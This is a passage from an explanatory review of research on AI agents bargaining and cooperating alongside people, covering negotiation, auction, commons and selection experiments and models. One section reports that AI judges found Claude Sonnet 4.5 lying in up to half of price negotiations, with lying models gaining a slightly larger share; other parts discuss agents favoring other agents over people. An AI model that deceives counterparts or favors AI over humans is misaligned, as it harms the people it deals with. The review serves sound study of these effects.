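The two scenarios differed in more than the number of issues, so comparing them doesn't establish that people hold their own once a deal involves more than price. Students were always the sellers in Main Street, while roles in Hire Talent were assigned at random. They did Main Street in class and Hire Talent as a take-home assignment, right after coaching on deals with several issues. No students negotiated with each other over the Main Street property, so it isn't known how much a student seller would have got from a human buyer, and the seller's position may simply have been weaker.

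GPT-5 didn't buy the property from any AI sellers either, so although its 60.3 percent is evidence of strong bargaining, we can't infer from it whether GPT-5 would have been more generous to an AI seller.

The students also negotiated with each other in a different job-offer scenario, where trades between issues could increase the total surplus. Student pairs reached 87 percent of the maximum surplus on average. Pairs of GPT-5 agents reached 96 percent, while pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents reached 80 percent. An agent could therefore have a good reason to prefer some AI counterparts to people, but not others. Giving Claude a tool to track the negotiation and plan its moves raised its result to 90 percent.

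Skill at bargaining can include a willingness to deceive. In matches between models, AI judges counted how often each one lied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied in 50 percent of cases when price was the only issue and 23 percent when there were several. Claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check, and they make up most of a negotiation about price. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share. A model that always lied would be expected to get about 3 percentage points more against one that never did. Someone who loses money this way has suffered from a capability gap, but better training in negotiation would not be a fair remedy.

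### Chip trading, apart and together

People and machines can earn the same amount and still bargain very differently. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared them in a three-player chip-trading game. Green chips are worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player has private values for the other colors. If a blue chip is worth 20 cents to its owner and 90 cents to someone else, trading it can create 70 cents of surplus.

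In all, 216 people played in groups of three. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and to groups of Bayesian agents, programs written specifically for this game. A Bayesian agent tracks what the chips might be worth to the other players, rules out values that don't fit their decisions, and makes the offer with the highest expected gain.

People and machines played in separate groups. In the three-color version, groups of people achieved 59 percent of the maximum surplus and groups of GPT-4o agents 62 percent. The Bayesian agents achieved 74 to 80 percent, depending on the version, and Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42 to 45 percent.

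People mostly proposed trades that looked fair, such as one chip for one chip. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, and other models readily accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and other players often refused.

A generous GPT-4o agent does well among other generous agents because it gets back some of what it gives away. In a mixed market, a person who bargains hard could take its chips and return nothing, much as patient students exploited the fast robots. Qian and colleagues suggest that people might become more demanding once they recognize generous agents, and that repeated dealings with ruthless ones could weaken people's habit of making fair offers. Their experiment can't show which would happen.

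In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu and colleagues tested a mixed version of the game, in which 243 people decided each turn whether to trade by themselves or use AI. Groups with access to an AI delegate that could trade for them created more surplus than groups without AI, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Players who didn't delegate any of their offers earned 21.6 percent more than people in the groups without AI. Early in their paper, Zhu and colleagues present this as a benefit that delegates bring to unassisted counterparts by putting better offers on the table, but their own analysis gives several reasons to doubt that interpretation.

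The comparison group came from an earlier experiment by Qian and colleagues, so players weren't randomly assigned to games with or without delegates. The "unassisted" players had also chosen to make their own offers, and some may have used the delegate to respond to other people's offers. If good bargainers were more likely to rely on themselves, the unassisted players would have earned more even if the delegates had no effect. They averaged 0.218 of the maximum group surplus, slightly more than the 0.201 averaged by players who delegated in the same games. The average in the groups without AI was 0.179.

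Games with an AI advisor had about as many accepted AI-assisted offers as the delegate games, 158 compared with 160, and those offers created nearly as much surplus. If good AI offers helped everyone else, players who ignored the advisor should therefore have benefited too. Instead, they earned slightly less than people in the groups without AI, though that difference could easily be chance.

The 21.6 percent gain could also be due to chance, since its p-value is 0.054, or 0.16 after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment therefore provides only weak evidence that delegates help the people around them, and no good evidence that they harm them. Zhu and colleagues say that a proper test would require randomly assigning some players to delegate.

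The screen also hid who was using AI, so players and agents couldn't favor or penalize an offer because of a label. They might still have reacted to its style.

### Better and worse agents

If most traders use agents, the quality of the agent may matter more than whether a person has one. Anthropic tested this in Project Deal, a market where its staff sold each other their belongings. Each of the 69 participants had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents did all the bargaining without asking for approval.

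The experimenters ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. Only one of the all-Opus runs was real, meaning that participants exchanged the goods afterward. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

The evidence on agent quality includes the mixed runs, where the deals were simulated. In those runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Across all four runs, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost people more than a tenth of the price, whether they were buying or selling. Differences on single items could be much larger. Haiku sold a broken folding bike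 for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't make up for a weaker model. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices. After adjusting for asking price, the instruction had no significant effect on sale prices. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

Participants with the weaker model didn't seem to notice that they were losing money. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce.

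This isn't surprising for single deals. Someone who sells a bike for $38 may be happy if they would have accepted $30, because they never see the $65 that another agent would have got. But participants also saw their results from all four runs side by side and still showed no clear preference for the better agent, which is more worrying. In an ordinary market, where people see only one set of results, complaints would be an even less reliable sign of who is losing.

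The participants were volunteers from an AI company who traded with colleagues, and all of them bargained through agents. Project Deal therefore shows that unequal agents can produce unequal results, but not how a person without an agent would have done. Both models were Claude models, and because no people bargained directly, the experiment could not have shown whether Opus treats other Claude agents better than it treats people.

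### The first offer usually wins

Fast robots lost money in the auctions because they kept changing their prices while people waited. In Bansal and colleagues' simulated market, the buyer doesn't wait, and speed is a large advantage. In most cases, the first proposal to arrive was 10 to 30 times as likely to win as later ones. In such a market, a seller has more to gain from answering faster than from improving the product or cutting the price.

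All the traders were AI agents, so the effect on human sellers is an extrapolation, but it could be severe. Three equally good proposals would each win a third of the time if order made no difference, but even with GPT-4.1, the most balanced buyer, the third won only 13.3 percent of the time. At that rate, a person who always answered last would lose 60 percent of the sales they should have made.

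Buyers also lost out when a search returned more businesses. Bansal and colleagues found that when the number of results rose from three to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers had expected agents to find better deals with more results. They suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early, poor offer from one of them.

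When a search returned three identical businesses, agents running GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the first, second and third about equally often. Agents seem to start favoring the first offer when offers arrive one at a time and they can buy before seeing the rest.

That is a reason to expect a waiting period to work, since agents like these might compare offers properly if they saw them all at once. But a list of businesses differs from a list of priced offers, and Bansal and colleagues leave markets that mix people and AI agents to future work.

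## What happens to people in shared commons and groups that include AI agents?

In many groups, people depend on each other for help instead of competing for sales. Residents of an apartment building may share a battery, for example, and let software decide how much power each household draws from it. Agents in such a group can put people at a disadvantage just by helping other agents slightly more often, even if they take nothing from people.

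### How much a small preference costs

The donation game is a simple prisoner's dilemma in which each player decides whether to help the other. A player who helps loses c, and the other player gains b, which is larger than c. If c is 1 and b is 3, each player gains 2 when both help. When only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the other player gains 3.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people help everyone with probability 0.8, while agents help people with probability 0.8 and fellow agents with probability 0.9. Assume also that the population is large and matching is random, so the chance of meeting an agent equals a, the share of agents in the population.

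A person receives help 80 percent of the time and gives it equally often, so on average a person earns

0.8 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.6.

An agent also earns 1.6 when it meets a person. When it meets another agent, it earns 0.9 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. Its average lead over people is therefore

a(b − c)(0.9 − 0.8) = 0.2a.

If agents are a tenth of the population, they earn 0.02 more than people do, or about 1 percent of what a person earns. If they are nine tenths, they earn 0.18 more, or about 11 percent. The agents' preference is the same in both cases, but it benefits them only when two agents meet.

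People's average payoff stays at 1.6 however many agents there are, so they fall behind agents without becoming worse off. They do become worse off if agents can give only a limited amount of help. Suppose half the population are agents, and each agent can help only 80 percent of those it meets. To help 90 percent of fellow agents, it has to cut its help to people to 70 percent. People's average payoff then falls to 1.45, while agents' rises to 1.75. The teapot market has a similar limit, because a sale that goes to one seller can't go to another.

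The gap also grows if agents meet each other more often than by chance, as the fast robots did in the Wuhan auctions. If agents are a tenth of the population but half of their meetings are with other agents, they lead by 0.10, compared with 0.02 with random meetings.

### Agents that reward good behavior

So far, everyone's behavior has been fixed, but evolutionary models let people change theirs by copying others who do well. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) uses such a model to study people and AI agents playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A version published later has Filippo Zimmaro as first author.

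In each step of the model, one person compares their payoff with that of a randomly chosen member of the population, which may be a person or an agent. The person copies the other's behavior with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference)),

where the difference is the other's payoff minus the person's own. If β is zero, the person ignores payoffs and flips a coin. If β is large, the person nearly always copies someone who earns more. The agents never change their strategies.

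In this model, Samaritan agents help everyone, while discriminatory agents help only those who help others. "Discriminatory" here refers to how an agent responds to someone's behavior, not to whether that someone is human. A person can therefore get a discriminatory agent's help by cooperating, but cooperating would not get them the extra help that an agent reserves for machines.

Samaritan agents promote cooperation by example. A person who stops helping saves 1 and loses nothing, so selfish people always earn more, but they sometimes copy a Samaritan anyway. Discriminatory agents change the payoffs instead, because a person who stops helping loses their help, which was worth 3 in each meeting with an agent. People therefore earn more by helping when 3a is greater than 1, where a is the agents' share of the population, which means agents must make up more than a third of it.

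For a very large population, the model's equations give the share of agents needed for everyone to end up helping, provided some people help at the start.

| How strongly people copy higher earners | Samaritan agents needed | Discriminatory agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly (β = 0.1) | 10% | 33% |
| Moderately (β = 1) | 63% | 33% |
| Strongly (β = 5) | 99% | 33% |

Booker and colleagues found the same reversal in calculations with 100 people. Samaritans did better than discriminatory agents when people gave little weight to payoffs, but worse when people gave payoffs a lot of weight. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of the field, describes a related model by Hintze and Adami in which agents that mimic other players make cooperation easier to establish in a public goods game.

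Bargaining can work in a similar way. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) modeled the ultimatum game, where a proposer offers a share of a sum and both players get nothing if the receiver rejects it. Proposers could offer 50 or 10 percent, and receivers either accepted any offer or rejected anything below half. The model had 100 people in each role, plus some agents.

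Agents that always offered half did little to increase fairness when people strongly copied high earners. Receivers who accepted any offer still did at least as well as those who rejected low offers, so they had no reason to become stricter. Agents that rejected every offer below half worked better, and about 58 of them were enough to make fair offers and high expectations the norm among people.

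Song and colleagues got the same result with only about eight discriminatory proposers, which rewarded people for holding out by offering half to receivers who would reject anything less and 10 percent to everyone else. When the researchers varied the offers and other settings, these agents led to near-complete fairness in about half the combinations tested, compared with 88 percent for Samaritan proposers and receivers, alone or together.

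A purchasing agent that paid each seller the least that seller would accept would behave much like these discriminatory proposers. In the model, people respond by demanding more. A shopkeeper who needs the money this week may be unable to hold out for more, and would keep getting low offers.

The people in these models are simulated. They meet everyone equally often, and the discriminatory agents never misjudge them. Real people may also be less willing to copy a machine than a person. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* tested some of the same strategies on real people, who played repeatedly with a programmed partner. In these pairs, a partner that always cooperated encouraged people to cooperate about as much as one that copied their last move (a strategy called tit for tat). Compared with a partner that chose at random, the odds that people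 cooperated were 2.34 times as high if the partner always cooperated and 2.53 times as high if it played tit for tat.

### Who does the work in a mixed group?

Reliable agents can also lead people to contribute less. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024), in *The art of compensation*, simulated groups that had to raise enough contributions to avoid a likely disaster. The simulated people learned to contribute much less when the agents contributed reliably, and made up the difference when the agents contributed too little.

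An earlier experiment with real people, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), fits this pattern. Each player in a group of six started with 40 units of play money and could pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group collected 120 units, everyone kept what they had left; otherwise, there was a 90 percent chance that everyone would lose everything.

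Eight of the 12 all-human groups reached the target, as did 11 of the 16 groups with three people and three agents. The agents were simple programs that other participants had customized, taken from groups that had succeeded. Mixed groups succeeded about as often as all-human ones, but Terrucha and colleagues point out that people in mixed groups earned more on average. Players keep whatever they don't contribute, so the people were probably leaving more of the contributions to the agents. Even so, participants believed the agents contributed less than people did.

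Groups in which all six players used agents did better, with 20 of 23 reaching the target. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that choosing an agent in advance keeps people from going back on a cooperative plan. But with so few groups, the improvement could be due to chance. Payoffs also varied more in every version with agents, so a higher success rate doesn't mean that everyone benefited equally.

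### People and agents on the same roads

When language-model agents all make the same mistake, people can end up with the better part of a shared resource. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 20 players chose between two roads each day for 40 days. A road took 20 minutes when nearly empty and 100 minutes if everyone used it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip.

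Each day, players were told which road had been less crowded the day before and warned that many drivers might now switch to it. Groups of 20 people split up well between the roads, and their travel times averaged about 62 minutes. Groups of 20 agents, all running GPT-5.4 mini, averaged 96 minutes because nearly every agent predicted that the others would rush to the emptier road and chose the other one, which became congested.

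The researchers then mixed people and agents in 24 groups.

| Agents among the 20 players | People's average trip | Agents' average trip |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes |
| 10 | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes |
| 15 | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes |

With 15 agents, people took the emptier road 91 percent of the time. They didn't need to know how many players were agents, and they guessed badly when asked. When a quarter of the players were agents, the average guess was 63 percent.

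The agents weren't told that any people were playing, so they couldn't have favored either side. People did better because they played better, as in the auctions where patient students profited from robots that kept changing their prices. In a real city, however, the agents' passengers would lose the wasted time, and people who chose their own route would benefit.

This advantage may not last, but newer models won't necessarily remove it. When GPT-5.4 mini could reason before choosing, all-agent groups averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning, compared with about 92 without reasoning. But groups running the newer GPT-6 Luna, with its default reasoning, got stuck on one road even without a warning. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also avoided the emptier road more often after the warning, but the warning added only 3 to 5 minutes to their average trips.

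### When people choose their partners

None of these groups let members choose whom to deal with. Choice could protect people by letting them avoid agents that treat them badly, but people could also lose partners to agents.

*Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, by Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, reports an experiment with people and bots running GPT-4o. In each round, a person had 10 points and could keep them or invest them in one of two candidates. The investment tripled to 30 points, and the chosen candidate decided how many to return. Bots returned about 19 points on average, while people returned 11 or 12.

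When nothing identified the bots, selectors chose people about as often as bots. They did not notice that the two groups behaved differently, and they attributed some of the bots' generosity to people. By the last round of one experiment, they expected 13.7 points from human candidates, who returned 9.7.

When icons showed who was a bot, selectors chose people 59 percent of the time in the first two rounds. That share fell to 42 percent in the last five rounds, as selectors learned how much bots returned. The same researchers report this reversal in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (2025), which covers a larger set of three experiments with 975 participants.

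Human candidates lost business here because the bots offered more. The selectors were people, so this wasn't a case of AI agents favoring each other. The competition was unusual, though, because the bots had no use for the points they gave away. A person who returned 12 points kept 18, and would have had to give up another 7 to match the bots. A seller's agent in a real market has a principal who wants the money, so it probably wouldn't be as generous.

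In the bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, players labeled "AI" were no more generous than those labeled "human," and the penalty for the "AI" label showed little sign of shrinking over ten rounds. When players labeled "human" faced one opponent of each kind and made a deal with only one of them, the deal was with the "human" 62.9 percent of the time. The earnings gap between the two kinds of player was almost twice as large in groups where most players appeared human as in groups where most appeared to be AI. If real markets work similarly, people may lose some of this advantage as agents become more common.

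Generosity helps a bot get chosen, but doesn't necessarily make people cooperate with it. An investor gains from choosing a generous partner, but someone already paired with one may gain more by exploiting it. The review mentioned earlier reports that people often cooperate less with machines than with other people, and feel less guilty about exploiting them. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, 1,152 participants played cooperation games in which players could talk first. People cooperated with "fair" agents about as much as with other people, but cooperated less with selfish or purely cooperative agents.

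### Cutting ties in a network

Partner choice can also protect cooperative people from selfish ones. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) connected 16 people in a network where each could pay 5 cents per neighbor to give every neighbor 10 cents. Players could occasionally add or drop neighbors. Without bots, the share of people who cooperated fell from 65.1 to 36.4 percent over 30 rounds.

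The researchers then gave each person one bot as an extra neighbor. Neither bots that always cooperated nor bots that played tit for tat stopped the decline. Other bots also always cooperated but gave people extra chances to change their neighbors, and the results differed greatly depending on what the bots offered.

| What the bots offered people | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
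|---|---|---|
| A chance to drop a selfish neighbor | 60.4% | 79.4% |
| A chance to add or drop a neighbor chosen at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A chance to add a cooperative neighbor | 69.9% | 31.7% |

Offering people cooperative neighbors backfired because it also gave selfish people more neighbors to exploit. Dropping selfish neighbors let cooperative people cluster, and they gradually came to earn more than the selfish ones. Dropping selfish neighbors also worked when people knew which neighbors were bots.

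These bots judged people by their last move and helped them sort themselves, but did not choose partners of their own. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2025), language models chose their own neighbors in a similar game, but no people took part. In networks of eight agents running four small models, Mistral cooperated at least 94 percent of the time and Phi3 at most 37 percent. An agent that chose partners by their record would therefore have reason to avoid some AI agents and keep cooperative people.

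An agent that chose partners by identity would keep other AI agents as partners. In the donation game, agents that dealt only with each other would earn 1.8, even if they were a tiny minority. People would still earn 1.6 by helping each other, so being shut out wouldn't make them poorer in that game. Being shut out would make people poorer if the agents controlled something people couldn't get from each other, such as most of the orders in a market.

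## Can a small bias toward AI grow into a large disadvantage?

In the donation game, agents' slight preference for each other put them only about 1 percent ahead of people when agents were a small part of the population. Each meeting in the game started afresh, but in careers and markets one outcome affects the next. An application may have to pass several rounds of screening, and a shop that wins orders this month may find it easier to win more next month.

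### Many rounds of selection

Suppose that 100,000 human-written and 100,000 machine-written entries of equal quality go through a series of selections. Each stage passes 45 percent of the human-written entries and 55 percent of the machine-written ones. If the stages are independent, people's share of the survivors after n stages is

0.45ⁿ / (0.45ⁿ + 0.55ⁿ).

| Stages | Human-written entries left | Machine-written entries left | People's share |
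|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 45,000 | 55,000 | 45% |
| 5 | 1,845 | 5,033 | 27% |
| 10 | 34 | 253 | 12% |

The same ten-point gap reduces people's share more when the stages are strict. If 85 percent of people and 95 percent of AI agents passed each stage, people would have 36 percent of the places after five stages, compared with 0.4 percent if the pass rates were 5 and 15 percent.

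A tiny gap can have a similar effect over enough stages. In *Little Things Matter a Lot*, Kang (2024) imagines a law firm where a white lawyer has a 99 percent chance of staying at the firm each month and an Asian lawyer has a 98 percent chance. Becoming a partner takes 96 months, and 38.1 percent of the white lawyers and 14.4 percent of the Asian lawyers last that long. If the two groups started equal in size, 27 percent of the new partners would be Asian, the same share that people have after five stages at 45 and 55 percent. Kang concedes that such examples are stylized.

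*Beyond Gender Schemas* (Valian, 2005) describes a 1996 simulation by Martell, Lane and Emrich of a company with eight levels. Every level started with equal numbers of men and women, and a bias toward men accounted for 1 percent of the variability in promotion. After many rounds of promotion, the top level was 65 percent male.

A one percent bias is larger than it sounds. If men's and women's ratings follow bell curves of equal width, it means that a randomly chosen man outscores a randomly chosen woman about 56 percent of the time, which is close to the 45/55 example. If men were favored 55 to 45 at each of seven promotions, the top level would be 80 percent male. In the simulated company it was 65 percent male, probably in part because the women who were passed over remained candidates.

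*Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process* (Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald, 2024) replicated the simulation and found that the effect took decades of ordinary promotion cycles to build up. It also required a constant rating gap and employees who left at random at a low, constant rate. The effect shrank when more employees left, or when leaving depended more on performance. *Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007) found that smaller companies had more women near the top because fewer competitions separated the top from the bottom.

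These conditions are less reassuring for a market of software agents. Agents can make as many selections in an afternoon as a company makes in decades, and a model's bias may stay the same until its developer changes the model.

### When stages repeat the same judgment

The 45/55 calculation also assumes that each stage judges the entries independently. If the same model reads the same text five times and always reaches the same verdict, every entry that passes the first stage passes all five, and people keep 45 percent of the places.

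Stages can also be partly correlated, because some people write more like machines than others do. Suppose half of the human writers have a machine-like style and pass each stage 55 percent of the time, while the other half have a more personal style and pass 35 percent of the time. People's average pass rate at the first stage is still 45 percent, but they now have 36 percent of the places after five stages and 34 percent after ten. Their share never falls below a third, because nearly all the people who remain write like machines and face no disadvantage.

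So correlation protects people as a group but not every kind of writer. After ten stages, only about one in a hundred of the surviving human entries is written in the personal style.

It isn't known how closely real screening stages fit either picture. The hiring simulation by Xu and colleagues, for example, covered only one shortlist.

### One model, many employers

Correlation between selections is much worse for people when they need to succeed in only one of them. Suppose an applicant applies to five employers, and each would accept 45 percent of human-written applications and 55 percent of machine-written ones. If the employers judge independently, 5 percent of the human-written applications and 2 percent of the machine-written ones fail at all five. If the employers all use the same model, and it gives an application the same verdict every time, those figures rise to 55 percent and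 45 percent.

Human-written applications average 2.25 acceptances out of five, and machine-written ones 2.75, whether or not the employers share a model. But with a shared model, the same applicants get all the offers, and the rest can't make up for one rejection by trying elsewhere. Mistaken rejections are also harder to discover, because no employer hires the rejected applicants and finds out how good they are.

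Two employers that use the same model won't always get the same answer. Models often pick an option because of its position, so listing applicants in a different order could change the result. Employers also give different instructions and compare each applicant with different rivals. But using different models might not reduce the preference for AI-written prose much, because models from different companies share it.

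### Reputation and capital

Earlier wins can also make later wins easier. Valian, citing the sociologist Robert Merton, calls this the accumulation of advantage. The philosopher Ron Mallon, interviewed in *How Small Inequities Lead To Big Inequalities* (Lombrozo, 2017), gives wealth and educational records as examples of "accumulation mechanisms", which add up the effects of many small events. A shop's savings and customer reviews work the same way.

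Suppose, with invented numbers, that purchasing agents favor machine sellers by 10 percent and also pay attention to past sales. Let R be machine sellers' orders divided by human sellers' orders, starting at 1. Each month,

new R = 1.1 × (old R)ᵏ,

where k measures how strongly past sales attract new ones.

If k is 0, past sales don't matter, so R stays at 1.1 and people keep 48 percent of the orders. If k is 1, R grows by 10 percent every month, and people's share falls to 28 percent after ten months and 13 percent after twenty. If k is 0.5, R levels off at 1.21, and people keep 45 percent.

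The strength of the feedback can therefore matter more than the size of the bias. Even if agents favored machine sellers by 50 percent, people would keep 40 percent of the orders as long as past sales didn't affect new ones.

Real markets probably have some feedback. A shop with few orders has a short delivery record, and Phelps's formula gives a short record less weight. Its low profits also leave it less money for a better agent. But a buyer learns much less from a shop's thousandth review than from its tenth, so k may fall as the leading shops grow.

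Mallon calls this kind of reasoning a "how possibly" explanation. It shows that small biases could produce a large gap, but the same mechanisms also accumulate the effects of everything else, including events long past. For example, a seller whose agent replies faster and bargains better would also build up savings and good reviews. Even a huge lead for machine sellers therefore wouldn't show how much of it was due to AI favoring AI.

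### The gate tax

A seller can escape the bias against human prose by paying the gate tax, the cost of AI help. Suppose an assistant costs $20 a month. In the teapot market, AI help raised the price of a teapot by $1.50, so a seller would need to sell at least 14 a month to cover the fee. The fee is negligible for a shop that sells 1,000 teapots a month, but a shopkeeper who sells ten would spend $20 to gain $15.

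Of that $1.50, $1 came from better offers and $0.50 came from the purchasing agents' preference for machine-like text. Once every seller has an assistant, that preference no longer gives any of them an edge, but they all have to keep paying to avoid falling behind. The money spent on better offers isn't wasted in the same way, because buyers get clearer descriptions.

The tax is most harmful when agents ignore unassisted offers altogether. A new shopkeeper then has to pay before making a single sale.

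### How agents learn whom to trust

In these examples, the agents' bias stays fixed. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn from each other and also learn whom to trust.

Their simulated agents discuss yes-or-no questions. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker gives its opinion to a randomly chosen listener. Let p be the probability the listener gives to the speaker's opinion being right, and d the probability it gives to the speaker being unreliable, meaning that the speaker reports the opposite of the truth. The listener's probability of hearing that opinion is then

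Z = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d.

Z is low when a trusted speaker contradicts the listener or a distrusted speaker agrees with it. The listener then adjusts both its opinion and its trust in the speaker in the direction that would have made the message less surprising.

As a result, a listener moves toward the opinions of speakers it trusts and away from those of speakers it distrusts. It also trusts a speaker more after agreeing with it and less after disagreeing. Between the listener's opinion and its trust in the speaker, the less certain one changes more. If a listener is 90 percent sure that the message is wrong but only 70 percent sure that the speaker is reliable, the push on its trust is about four times as strong as the push on its opinion.

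Caticha and colleagues compared this rule with the behavior of a language model. The model's opinion moved in the predicted direction in 94.7 percent of 550 measurements, and its trust did so in 86.0 percent of 712 measurements.

They then gave every simulated agent a meaningless label, A or B, and made some agents biased. Let h be how much a listener agrees with a message, with negative values for disagreement. A biased listener replaces h with h + b if the speaker has the same label and with h − b otherwise.

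For example, suppose b is 0.5 and a listener mildly disagrees with a speaker, with h = −0.3. If the speaker belongs to the listener's own group, the listener reacts as if h were 0.2 and trusts the speaker more. If the speaker belongs to the other group, the listener reacts as if h were −0.8 and loses more trust than the message warrants. The strength of the bias is b, and a negative b means agents favor the other group. The fraction of agents with the bias is f_b.

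Simulations with 100 agents ended in one of four collective states, depending on b and f_b.

| Collective state | When it appears | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|
| Nondiscriminatory polarization | The bias is very weak or very rare | Form two opposed camps that have nothing to do with the labels |
| Discrimination with opinion alignment | Bias toward the agent's own group is widespread | Trust their own group, distrust the other and disagree with it |
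| Discrimination without opinion alignment | Bias toward the agent's own group is strong, but many agents are unbiased | Trust along group lines, while opinions don't follow the labels |
| Frustrated out-group favoritism | Bias toward the other group is widespread | Distrust their own group and trust the other, so no consistent camps form |

An audit of a single agent can estimate that agent's bias, b, but not f_b, the fraction of agents that are biased. If the audit finds that b is 1, trust may follow the labels because half of the other agents have the same bias, or the labels may hardly matter because almost none do. The auditor could also happen to pick an unbiased agent from a population that discriminates. Even testing every agent separately would give only b and f_b, and the outcome also depends on which questions the agents discuss. A single audit would be more informative if all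 the agents ran on the same model with similar instructions, because they would probably have the same bias.

Caticha and colleagues suggest that groups A and B could be people and AI agents, in which case a mild bias in each model might grow into discrimination against people. They haven't tested this on populations that mix people and AI agents.

The suggestion warrants caution, first because it relies on evidence of self-preference, which is small and inconsistent in many models. A better candidate for b is the slightly greater influence that AI majorities had on models in Soffer and colleagues' experiment. Second, the simulated agents lose nothing by distrusting a good partner, whereas Chen's agents showed much less favoritism when they lost points for it. Third, the result depends on how the agents learn, since Caticha and colleagues report that a simpler rule, Hebbian learning, doesn't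 lead to discrimination.

### Why group size matters

The number of agents can also change the outcome. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a naming game. In each encounter, two agents each choose one of two words, gaining 100 points if they match and losing 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and isn't told to reach a wider agreement, but groups usually settle on one word.

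The researchers tested 11 pairs of words with four models from 2024 and 2025. In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference the agents already had. In other cases, agents that began neutral developed a shared preference, or a group settled on the word its members had initially favored less.

Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 59.9 percent for groups of three to 72.0 percent for groups of ten, 98.1 percent for groups of 100, and effectively 100 percent for groups of 1,000. A few lucky matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one, so a slight tendency in how agents respond to their memories determines the result.

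The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Group size could also reverse a bias. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay", so a test with five agents would have missed the reversal.

Purchasing agents don't normally earn points for choosing the same seller as each other, so these results don't directly predict how they would treat people. A closer parallel is a market where agents must agree on a format for offers. If they slightly preferred structured data to email, a large market might almost always settle on structured data, which shopkeepers couldn't use without help, even if small trials had sometimes settled on email. Flint and colleagues studied only populations in which every agent used the same model, so a market with several models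 could behave differently.

### What keeps a small bias small

If purchasing agents undervalue human sellers, a reseller could profit by buying teapots from shopkeepers and selling them through an AI agent. This would avoid the $0.50 that shopkeepers lose on each teapot because of their human prose and the $1 they lose because they are labeled as people. Competition between resellers would raise the price shopkeepers receive until the loss from AI favoring was no larger than the cost of going through a reseller. This works less well for job applicants, because their work is harder to resell.

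Cheap AI help also limits the damage, and many people already use it. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, analyzed nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program in public policy. In the 2025 cycle, a detection tool flagged at least one essay as mainly AI-written for 56 percent of applicants, even though the program prohibited AI. The share was 69.3 percent among international applicants and 38.6 percent among domestic ones. Essay quality improved after ChatGPT's release, mostly in grammar, style and clarity, and especially for international applicants.

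But human readers seem to have penalized AI-written essays. Isley and colleagues compared similar applicants in the 2023 and 2024 cycles and found that each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5 percentage point lower chance of admission, or about 3.5 points in total for a typical applicant who used AI. When the researchers also adjusted for essay quality, the penalty was about 6 points. They couldn't rule out that other differences between the applicants contributed to these results.

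People who write without AI can also suffer this penalty, because readers can't always tell human text from AI text. In a separate test, admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, but the detection tool classified about a third of those essays as wholly or partly human-written. Readers may also have been punishing applicants for breaking the rules, and a buyer would not have that reason to mark down a teapot description.

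In a selection process with several stages, human readers can cancel out a model's bias. If a model passes 45 percent of human-written entries and 55 percent of machine-written ones, and human readers then do the reverse, people again get half of the places. That protection disappears if an AI agent replaces the human readers.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to society as a whole. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government without a sudden AI takeover.

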